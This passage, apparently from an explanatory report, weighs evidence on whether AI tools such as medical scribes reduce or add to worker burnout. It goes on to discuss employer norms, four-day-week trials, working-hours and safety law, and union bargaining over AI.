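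Afshar and Baumann found no sign that the effect faded during the trial. But burnout comes from chronic stress, and even 24 weeks is short. A scribe might make people less tired for half a year without changing whether they burn out over five years. Participants in Wisconsin also had to be willing to use the scribe, and the Los Angeles researchers recruited through department emails and referrals from managers, so neither trial shows what happens when an employer gives the tool to people who don't want it.

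Sucharitrak also cites a third trial, published in 2026, in which doctors used two scribes in random order and both burnout and time on notes fell. If every doctor had one scribe or the other throughout, the trial provides good evidence about which scribe is better, but much weaker evidence about whether either is better than no scribe.

### Whether doctors saw more patients

An AI scribe could leave doctors as busy as before if they fill the time they save with more appointments. Neither of the two main trials set out to measure this. The best evidence comes from Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues. Their April 2026 study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, covered 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems and compared 1,809 who got access to a scribe with others in the same specialties who did not.

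For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, clinicians with an AI scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on notes and about 13 fewer minutes on patient records overall, including notes. The time they spent on records outside working hours stayed about the same. They also saw about one more patient every two weeks, or one more every week if they used the scribe for at least half of their visits.

Suppose a doctor has 24 hours of appointments a week, each lasting 30 minutes (both figures are invented). She would save about 40 minutes a week on records and spend about 15 of those minutes on the extra half appointment. Most of the time saved would not go into seeing patients, although Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that some of it goes into other work, such as answering messages and checking test results.

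The extra half patient is relative to the comparison group. Unadjusted visits fell in both groups during the study, from 28.2 to 26.8 a week among clinicians who got a scribe and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the rest. Many doctors with a scribe were therefore seeing fewer patients than before, though probably more than they would have without it.

Other studies found similarly small changes. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) found 0.8 more visits a week, a rise of 2.8%. UCSF is also one of the five health systems in the larger study, so the two studies overlap. Doctors at the Providence health system billed for more services without seeing more patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians*.

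None of the five health systems required doctors to see more patients in return for an AI scribe. A hospital that has to justify the cost might. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes a warning that health systems would "risk squandering the benefits of time savings" if they required this. The exhaustion results come from places where doctors mostly kept the time they saved, so they may not apply to a hospital that requires doctors to see more patients.

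Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure burnout. But Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, told RheumNow that time savings this small were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout" in earlier research. This agrees with the DAX Copilot result, where exhaustion fell without a clear time saving.

### Before-and-after studies

Several larger studies followed clinicians over time without a comparison group and report some of the biggest improvements. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which covered 263 clinicians at six health systems, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Other studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed found drops of 7 to 26 percentage points.

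These drops probably overstate the effect. People are most likely to sign up for help when they feel worst, and some would have felt better a month later anyway. A holiday or a quieter season between the two surveys would also look like an effect of the scribe. The study with the 7-point drop took place at Sutter Health, which has invested in Abridge, the maker of the scribe being tested.

Low response rates are another problem. The largest study in the review had 1,430 participants at Mass General Brigham and Emory Healthcare, and burnout at Mass General Brigham fell by 21 percentage points after six weeks. But Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025) reports that only about 30% of the 873 users there answered the survey at six weeks, so the drop is based on around 260 people. At 12 weeks, 22% answered. At Emory, 11% of 557 users answered. Doctors who had stopped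 using the scribe or were exhausted may have been less likely to reply.

Gong and colleagues combined three before-and-after studies and found that the odds of burnout fell by about half (an odds ratio of 0.47). If half of a hospital's doctors had burnout at the start, that would lower the share to about 32%. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects to expect in a new setting, runs from 0.06 to 3.82. For the same hospital, that corresponds to a share between 6% and 79%. The interval is so wide partly because there are only three studies, and Gong and colleagues rate the evidence on burnout as low certainty.

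Nurses took part in only 3 of the 21 studies. Sucharitrak argues that AI often moves work instead of removing it, and that some of the doctors' paperwork may end up with nurses and assistants. If this hypothesis is right, a study that surveys only doctors would miss the added strain on those other staff while recording the doctors' relief.

### Surveys of workers

One-off surveys cover many more occupations but are much weaker evidence of cause and effect. In August 2026, days after the Dagens PS article warned of "factories of burnout", UKG published a survey that found less burnout among frontline workers who used AI. It covered 8,200 people in ten countries whose jobs require them to be physically present, such as nurses, shop staff and factory workers. Of those who used AI, 41% reported burnout, compared with 54% of those who did not (Davison, 2026, *Frontline workers using AI less likely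 to burn out*).

These figures do not fit the survey's headline result, that 76% of frontline workers have burnout. The overall rate must lie between the rates for users and non-users, and since slightly more than a third of the workers used AI, it should be about 50%. UKG may have used a stricter definition of burnout for the comparison, but Davison gives no explanation.

Differences between countries could explain much of the gap. In the survey, 84% of frontline workers in India used AI, compared with 28% in the United States. To illustrate with invented burnout rates, suppose UKG had surveyed equal numbers of workers in these two countries, and 40% of the Indian workers and 55% of the American workers had burnout whether or not they used AI. Then 44% of AI users and 52% of non-users would have burnout, even though AI had no effect. Differences between industries could also contribute,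 since only 27% of healthcare workers used AI, compared with 38% in professional services, and hospital work is exhausting for reasons unrelated to software.

UKG sells AI software for managing staff, so it has an interest in the result. But it also published less flattering findings, including that a third of workers would quit if their employer forced them to use AI in ways that made no sense.

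A Telus Health survey of 1,000 workers in Singapore had a similar result. Employees whose organisations discouraged AI scored more than 11 points lower on mental health than those whose organisations promoted it, according to The Straits Times' *Why AI’s gains could come with a burnout cost* (2026). Jennifer Jordan, who wrote the article, doubts that limiting AI harmed anyone. She thinks organisations that restrict AI may have stricter cultures in general, which may be why their staff are worse off.

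Surveys that ask people how tiring it is to work with AI, such as the Chinese study that Eriksen described and BCG's on "AI brain fry", have more negative results than UKG's. But they contradict UKG's result less directly than they seem to. BCG also found lower burnout scores among people who used AI to replace routine tasks, and the Chinese study, as Eriksen describes it, didn't compare people who use AI with people who don't.

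Jordan also cites a study of working hours in jobs exposed to AI, very probably the one by Jiang and colleagues, but writes that the study does not prove AI causes burnout.

### Why the results conflict

People who take up AI differ from those who don't, sometimes in ways that make AI look harmful. In Rotenstein and colleagues' study, the clinicians who got an AI scribe had already been seeing about two more patients a week than the others and spending about 20 minutes more on records for every eight hours of appointments. After getting the scribe, they spent about six minutes less on records than the others. A survey that asked both groups only at the end would have found almost no difference and missed most of the improvement.

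If overworked people turn to AI for help, surveys will tend to find more burnout among users even where AI helps them. Surveys can also be biased the other way, because employers that can afford new software may also have enough staff, and people who are already exhausted may have no energy to learn a new tool. Without data from before people started using AI, researchers can't tell from a survey which bias is larger.

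The effect also depends on the task. Doctors who check a scribe's draft remember the conversation, so they can usually spot a mistake quickly, although the Los Angeles doctors said clinically significant errors still occurred "occasionally". Other medical AI gives people more to look at. In a study of an AI sepsis warning system in a paediatric emergency department, the staff's workload score rose from 43 to 57 out of 100. Radiologists at a German hospital took 23.1 minutes to read prostate scans with AI, compared with 15.7 without it, and felt no less burdened.

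Results also depend on what AI replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study in which emergency doctors spent 4.3 minutes on each adult patient's notes with an AI scribe, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. So the same software could reduce the workload of a doctor who used to type every note but increase it for one who used to have a human scribe.

Doctors also have less room for task expansion than the workers at the Berkeley company. A doctor's appointments largely fix how many patients she sees, and she is unlikely to take on work outside her role just because AI makes it easier. A product manager who saves an hour can immediately start something else. This is probably the main reason to be careful about applying the scribe trials' results to technology companies, where the problem was extra work.

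Freedom to choose may explain part of the difference too. In the job demands-resources model, control over one's work is a resource, and the doctors in the trials had plenty of it. They had volunteered, and in Los Angeles they didn't use the scribe in about 70% of visits. Engineers whose employer orders them to double their output with AI get new demands along with the tool and have little control over either.

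Ky Decker, the American developer who resigned over rising productivity demands linked to AI, seems to have been in a position more like theirs. Jacobs mentions Decker as an example of "AI burnout" but does not say whether Decker met any definition of burnout, or whether the employer would have raised its demands without AI. The story illustrates how higher expectations can drive someone out of a job, but it can't show how often that happens, since a developer who uses AI, works normal hours and feels fine is unlikely to make the news.

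### Fear of losing one's job

AI can also cause strain among people who never use it. In UKG's survey, two in three frontline workers worried that AI might replace them, and almost as many (65%) worried that a colleague skilled in AI could take their job. One in four said AI had already taken over part of their job.

Nearly half were doing something to "prove their worth", such as learning new skills, taking on extra projects, or working long hours or while ill. Dan Schawbel of Workplace Intelligence, which carried out the study with UKG, said this fear could lead people to work even more hours to impress their bosses. If so, AI would be adding to the workload of people whose tasks it has not changed. But the survey did not measure how many extra hours respondents worked, and learning a new skill is not in itself a sign of burnout.

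Comparing AI users with non-users misses this effect. If a warehouse announces that it is testing AI and everyone there becomes more anxious, burnout might rise by ten percentage points in both groups, leaving the gap between them unchanged. The comparison could even make AI look helpful if people who use the software find it less threatening than people who have only heard about it.

The scribe trials capture almost none of this strain, because few of the doctors had reason to think that a note-taking program would replace them. The people who used to write their notes had more reason to worry. As Wisconsin's health system expanded its use of AI, the number of its clinicians using virtual scribes, who usually write notes remotely, fell from 250 to 35, and the cost of the service fell by $4.4 million, according to Afshar and Baumann. The trial measured exhaustion among the clinicians but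 not among the scribes.

### Doubting one's own value

Jordan describes a strain that does not depend on workload or fear of dismissal. An executive in a class she was teaching told her, "Sometimes, I wonder why I bother going to work at all." She writes that he could no longer see where he fitted in as machines took over the tasks that had defined his job, though he was not burnt out in the usual sense.

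Jordan gives the example of a lawyer who spends half an hour finding the one clause in an AI-written contract that could have made the client liable. The client sees the finished contract and doesn't know what the lawyer prevented. Checking AI output often goes unnoticed in this way, because other people don't see the errors it catches. She also worries that people who spend more of the day with software and less with colleagues will feel isolated, which in the model's terms is a loss of support.

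On a burnout questionnaire, the executive might score low on exhaustion but high on cynicism, and report little sense of accomplishment. A study that measured only exhaustion, or an employer that watched only for long hours, would count him as healthy.

Jordan offers an anecdote and a plausible argument, but cites no study of how common the feeling is. The Wisconsin trial comes closest to testing her argument, because it measured fulfilment separately from burnout. Fulfilment rose by 0.14 points on the five-point scale, too little to meet the trial's threshold for significance, while the burnout score fell by 0.44. So work did not feel less meaningful with the scribe, though it did not feel much more meaningful either.

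Nearly all of the ten clinicians interviewed after the trial said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the health system took the scribe away. They described paying more attention to their patients. Writing notes was probably never what made them want to be doctors. A translator who now spends the day correcting AI translations has lost more of the work she trained for, and could feel much more like Jordan's executive even if she works fewer hours.

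## What employers, workers and governments can do

Unlike the doctors with AI scribes, staff at the Berkeley company had no fixed list of appointments to limit the extra work they took on. Ranganathan and Ye therefore want employers to agree norms with their staff on how people use AI, when they stop and which extra work they should take on. They call these norms an *AI practice*.

### What an AI practice involves

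An AI practice has three parts. One is *intentional pauses*, which are short, planned moments for thinking rather than resting. For example, before a team settles a major decision, someone has to give one argument against it and explain how the decision serves the company's goals. This could stop a team from building a feature just because AI has made it easy.

*Sequencing* means deciding when work moves forward, so people don't react to every AI output as it arrives. A team might deliver non-urgent notifications in batches, hold updates until people reach a natural break, and set aside uninterrupted hours. *Human grounding* is protected time with colleagues, such as short check-ins. Ye told Counts it keeps work from becoming "entirely solo and tool-mediated". The researchers also think creative ideas depend on hearing several people's views, while AI offers a single blended one.

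Ranganathan and Ye write that asking employees to regulate themselves "isn't a winning strategy". They don't argue the point at length, but their findings suggest a reason. People often enjoyed the extra work, and some noticed its downsides only in hindsight. Someone who slows down alone may also look lazy beside colleagues who don't, and a rule for the whole team avoids that problem.

The article reports no test of any of this. Its claim that with sequencing "workers experience less fragmentation" while teams get as much done as before is a prediction, although it is worded as a result.

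Experiments outside AI give sequencing some support. In 2015 Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn asked 124 adults to check email only three times a day for one week and as often as they liked for another, in random order. They felt less stressed during the restricted week. In a later two-week experiment with 237 people, Nicholas Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues delivered some participants' phone notifications in three daily batches. This group felt more attentive and productive than those who got notifications as usual. Participants who received no notifications gained little and felt more anxious, so batching notifications seems to work better than turning them off.

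These experiments were short and relied on people's own ratings. Unlike an email, an AI agent often stops working while it waits for a reply, so an employer that wants sequencing has to accept some idle agents. Nobody appears to have measured how much output would be lost.

### Targets, staffing and checking time

An AI practice can leave the amount of work unchanged. Ranganathan and Ye say it covers how work "should and should not expand", but none of its three parts (pauses, batches and check-ins) limits the number of tasks. They change how people get through their work, while managers still decide how much work there is and how many people share it.

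Protected time with colleagues can lengthen the week if targets stay the same. The invented worker's manager kept raising her target until she was doing 17 tasks a week at two and a half hours each, or 42.5 hours. If her company adds half an hour a day of protected time, she works 45 hours. To fit that time into a 40-hour week, her manager has to lower the target to 15 tasks. The company can give up the other two because she would still be doing 50% more than before AI.

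Managers also set targets too high when they leave out checking time. If a task takes two hours with AI and another hour and a half to check, a manager who counts only the two hours will expect 20 tasks in a 40-hour week. Those tasks would take 70 hours, and only 11 can be finished in 40. Engineers who repair colleagues' AI-written code also need time set aside for that work, even when they do it informally.

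Hiring more reviewers is a more expensive option. The software company that ordered its engineers to double their output would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it ended up with to keep each one's workload at its old level without relying on AI.

American employers have another reason to avoid hiring because they pay for health insurance per person rather than per hour, the sociologist Juliet Schor writes in *Americans Are Overworked. Could AI Change That?*, an extract in Behavioral Scientist from her book on the four-day week. Five people working 48 hours a week work the same total hours as six people working 40, but the employer insures one person fewer. If the five are on salaries, the employer also pays no extra wages for the longer hours.

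An AI practice can still help despite these objections. A team can start batching notifications right away without a budget, and if its pauses lead it to drop weak projects, its workload will fall too. But an employer that adopts the norms and keeps raising targets has probably addressed only the smaller part of the problem.

### Trials of the four-day week

Employers could also share the gains as time off, which has far more evidence behind it than an AI practice does. In July 2025, Wen Fan, Schor and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* on a six-month trial of a four-day week with no pay cut, covering 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Each organisation first spent about eight weeks reorganising its work, for instance by cutting unnecessary meetings, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet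 Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*.

Average burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, The Jerusalem Post reported. The drop was about as large as in the Wisconsin trial of AI scribes, though the two studies used different questionnaires. Job satisfaction and mental health also improved, and physical health improved slightly. None of these improvements occurred at 12 comparison companies that had shown interest in the scheme but did not take part. Those companies had only about 290 employees in total (Thompson, 2025, *Four-Day Work Week Benefits Workers, Employers, Study Says*).

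In the four-day workweek trial, working time fell by about five hours a week on average, not the eight in a full day off, so many people must have done some of the fifth day's work at other times. Dolan (2025) writes in *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* that the people whose hours fell most also reported the largest improvements. This pattern is consistent with shorter hours reducing burnout, but it would also appear if people with manageable workloads found it easiest both to take the day off and to feel better.

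The companies volunteered, and were probably those most confident that a shorter week would suit them. Staff also had a reason to give favourable answers if they wanted to keep the shorter week. The improvements were still there after 12 months, which makes a brief novelty effect unlikely, but the follow-up covered only companies in the trial. Fan would like governments to offer tax credits to companies that agree to be selected at random for a shorter week.

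Earlier evidence was much weaker. Ten days before Fan and colleagues published, the Finnish economist Antti Kauhanen complained in Etla's *Nelipäiväinen työviikko?* that widely reported studies from Iceland and Britain had no comparison group and came from organisations that campaign for a four-day week. Fan and colleagues did use a comparison group, but the second criticism still partly applies because one of them, Schor, publicly argues for a 32-hour week.

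Other research has mostly found similar results. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of shorter hours at full pay, found better mental health in nine of the 11 sets of results that measured it and better work–life balance in all 11. General health improved in only seven of 12, and one study reported slightly worse perceived health among blue-collar workers.

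AI seems to have played almost no part in the four-day week trials. Companies found the time by reorganising work, and only one of the senior managers Schor talked to, Matt Juniper of Praxis, brought up AI. The trials therefore can't show that AI saves enough time for a four-day week. But the companies in them made collective changes that individual AI users find hard to make alone, such as cancelling a meeting for everyone.

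That preparation probably matters a lot. Dougal Sutherland, a psychologist whose firm sells well-being services, told the Science Media Centre in *Global study finds 4-day work week linked to improved wellbeing* that cutting hours without it was unlikely to work as well. At the employment company Safeguard Global, some staff worked longer from Monday to Thursday to earn their Friday off, which led to burnout, and others secretly worked on Fridays, so the chief executive dropped the mandatory four-day week, according to Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026). An employer that removes a day but no tasks is likely to see similar problems, because fitting 40 hours of work into four days means ten-hour days.

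Forecasts of how many people AI could move to a shorter week are shaky. Schor cites an estimate by the Autonomy Institute, a British research group, that AI could let 35 million American workers, or 28% of the workforce, move to a 32-hour week by 2033, and let 128 million, or 71%, reduce their hours by at least 10%. The first pair of figures implies a workforce of 125 million and the second pair implies 180 million, so the two percentages can't be shares of the same workforce.

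### Limits on working hours

The European Union limits the average working week to 48 hours, including overtime. Employers can normally average the hours over four months, and collective agreements can extend that to a year. Countries may let individual workers agree to work longer, and may exempt senior managers and others who set their own hours. Workers are entitled to 11 hours of rest in every 24, a day off each week on top of that, and a break if they work more than six hours in a day.

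These rules would limit the sprints at AI companies but not prevent them. With 11 hours of rest a day and one day off a week, nobody can work more than 78 hours a week for long, so several weeks in a row above 90 hours would be illegal for anyone the rules fully cover. But someone could work four 78-hour weeks and stay within the 48-hour average by working just under 39 hours a week for the next 13 weeks.

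United States federal law sets no general cap on adults' working hours, though it limits hours in a few jobs such as truck driving. Employers must pay many workers extra after 40 hours a week, and Schawbel (2026) notes in *AI will not give you Fridays off* that this threshold has not changed since 1940. Many salaried professionals, including software developers, don't qualify for overtime pay. Schawbel, who has studied shorter weeks for seven years, sees no federal four-day-week law coming soon. Schor (2025) told a Senate committee in October 2025 that the country would not reach a 32-hour week without government help, and that employers will lay people off if AI raises productivity while the week stays the same. She also mentioned a bill for a four-day week in Maine.

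Limits on working hours don't reduce the intensity of work. A designer who goes from producing four layouts in a 40-hour week to producing six stays within the limits, however tired she is. The limits also work poorly when people send occasional AI prompts outside their normal hours. If a worker in the EU sends a prompt at 10 p.m. and starts work at 8:30 the next morning, she has had ten and a half hours of rest, less than the 11 hours EU law generally requires. But it is debatable whether a prompt she chose to send counts as working time, and her employer may never learn of it.

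Rights to disconnect don't fit this behaviour well either. Since 2017, France has required companies with at least 50 employees to negotiate over after-hours contact. Employees in Australia can refuse to read or answer out-of-hours messages from their employer unless the refusal is unreasonable. Both laws deal with other people intruding on a worker's free time. At the Berkeley company, people wrote to the AI on their own initiative, so there was often no message from a manager to refuse.

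### Safety law and work intensity

Safety law is broader than limits on working hours because it concerns harm. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to assess risks to health in every aspect of work. These include *psychosocial risks*, such as excessive demands or a lack of control, though the directive doesn't name them.

| How AI can add to work | Limits on hours and rest in the EU | Right to disconnect | Duty to assess risks |
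|---|---|---|---|
| Wider duties in the same hours | No | No | Yes |
| More checking and switching per hour | No | No | Yes |
| Prompting through lunch | Partly | No | Yes |
| Evening prompts people choose to send | Partly | Rarely | Yes |
| Evening messages from a manager | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Long sprints | Yes, with exceptions | Partly | Yes |

The measures in the last column are weaker than they look. An inspector can check whether someone worked 52 hours, but no law sets a safe limit on how many AI agents one person may supervise or how many pull requests a reviewer may read in a day. An employer can also write a risk assessment while changing very little.

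New South Wales has gone furthest in applying this duty to AI. In 2026 it became the first Australian state to regulate the safety risks of "digital work systems" (algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms). NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) requires employers to consider whether allocating work by or with such a system creates "excessive or unreasonable workloads", and to protect workers, as far as is reasonably practicable, from risks that the allocation creates.

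That wording suits a warehouse where software assigns jobs better than it suits the Berkeley company, where people took on extra work that no system had assigned. A second, broader duty in the same law, to protect workers from risks arising from the *use* of digital work systems, could cover such cases. The law firm Mallesons reports in *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws* that many commentators think the state's existing safety law already covered them. It also notes that the new law doesn't define "excessive" or "unreasonable".

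Most of the opposition was to inspections. Union representatives with a permit will be able to inspect a system they suspect breaches safety law, after giving at least 48 hours' notice. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to A$66,770. Business groups fear that unions will gain access to emails and personnel files, and the state's conservative opposition has promised to repeal the changes if it wins the next election. The inspection power can't take effect until at least a month after the regulator, SafeWork NSW, publishes inspection guidelines.

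The rest of Australia may follow. ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026) reports that an October 2026 review of the country's model safety laws called for a national AI strategy that would cover work allocation, work intensity and workers' loss of control. This is only a recommendation, but it mentions work intensity directly, which few legal proposals on AI do.

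### What unions are asking for

Unions can bargain over staffing, targets and other matters that an AI practice doesn't cover. Schor credits stronger unions, along with welfare states and more equal incomes, for Europe's shorter hours. By her calculation, the United States has used less than 8% of its productivity growth since 1973 to reduce working hours, compared with 25 to 38% in Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and France.

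So far, unions have won more on jobs than on workload. The American Federation of Teachers offers its branches model contract language on AI that includes workload protections (AFT, 2026). One contract win it lists, at Eastern Illinois University, rules out layoffs that result directly from generative AI. That helps with workload indirectly, because staff don't have to take on laid-off colleagues' duties, but the university can still expect more of each person. In health care, MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reports that Kaiser Permanente and an alliance of unions agreed to give workers a say in decisions about AI. Workers could use it to raise workload when tools are being chosen.

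Many employers do not want to negotiate over AI. *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (Canadian HR Reporter, 2026) reports that the unions met resistance when they raised AI in contract talks that year. In British Columbia, Crystal Braunwarth of the province's labour federation said employers were "flat out refusing", on the grounds that AI is moving too fast and nobody knows yet what it is. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) reports her reply that film and theatre workers in the province already have a contract that defines AI and protects them from some of its effects. Fast change does not justify refusing such clauses, since employers and unions can renegotiate them often as AI develops.
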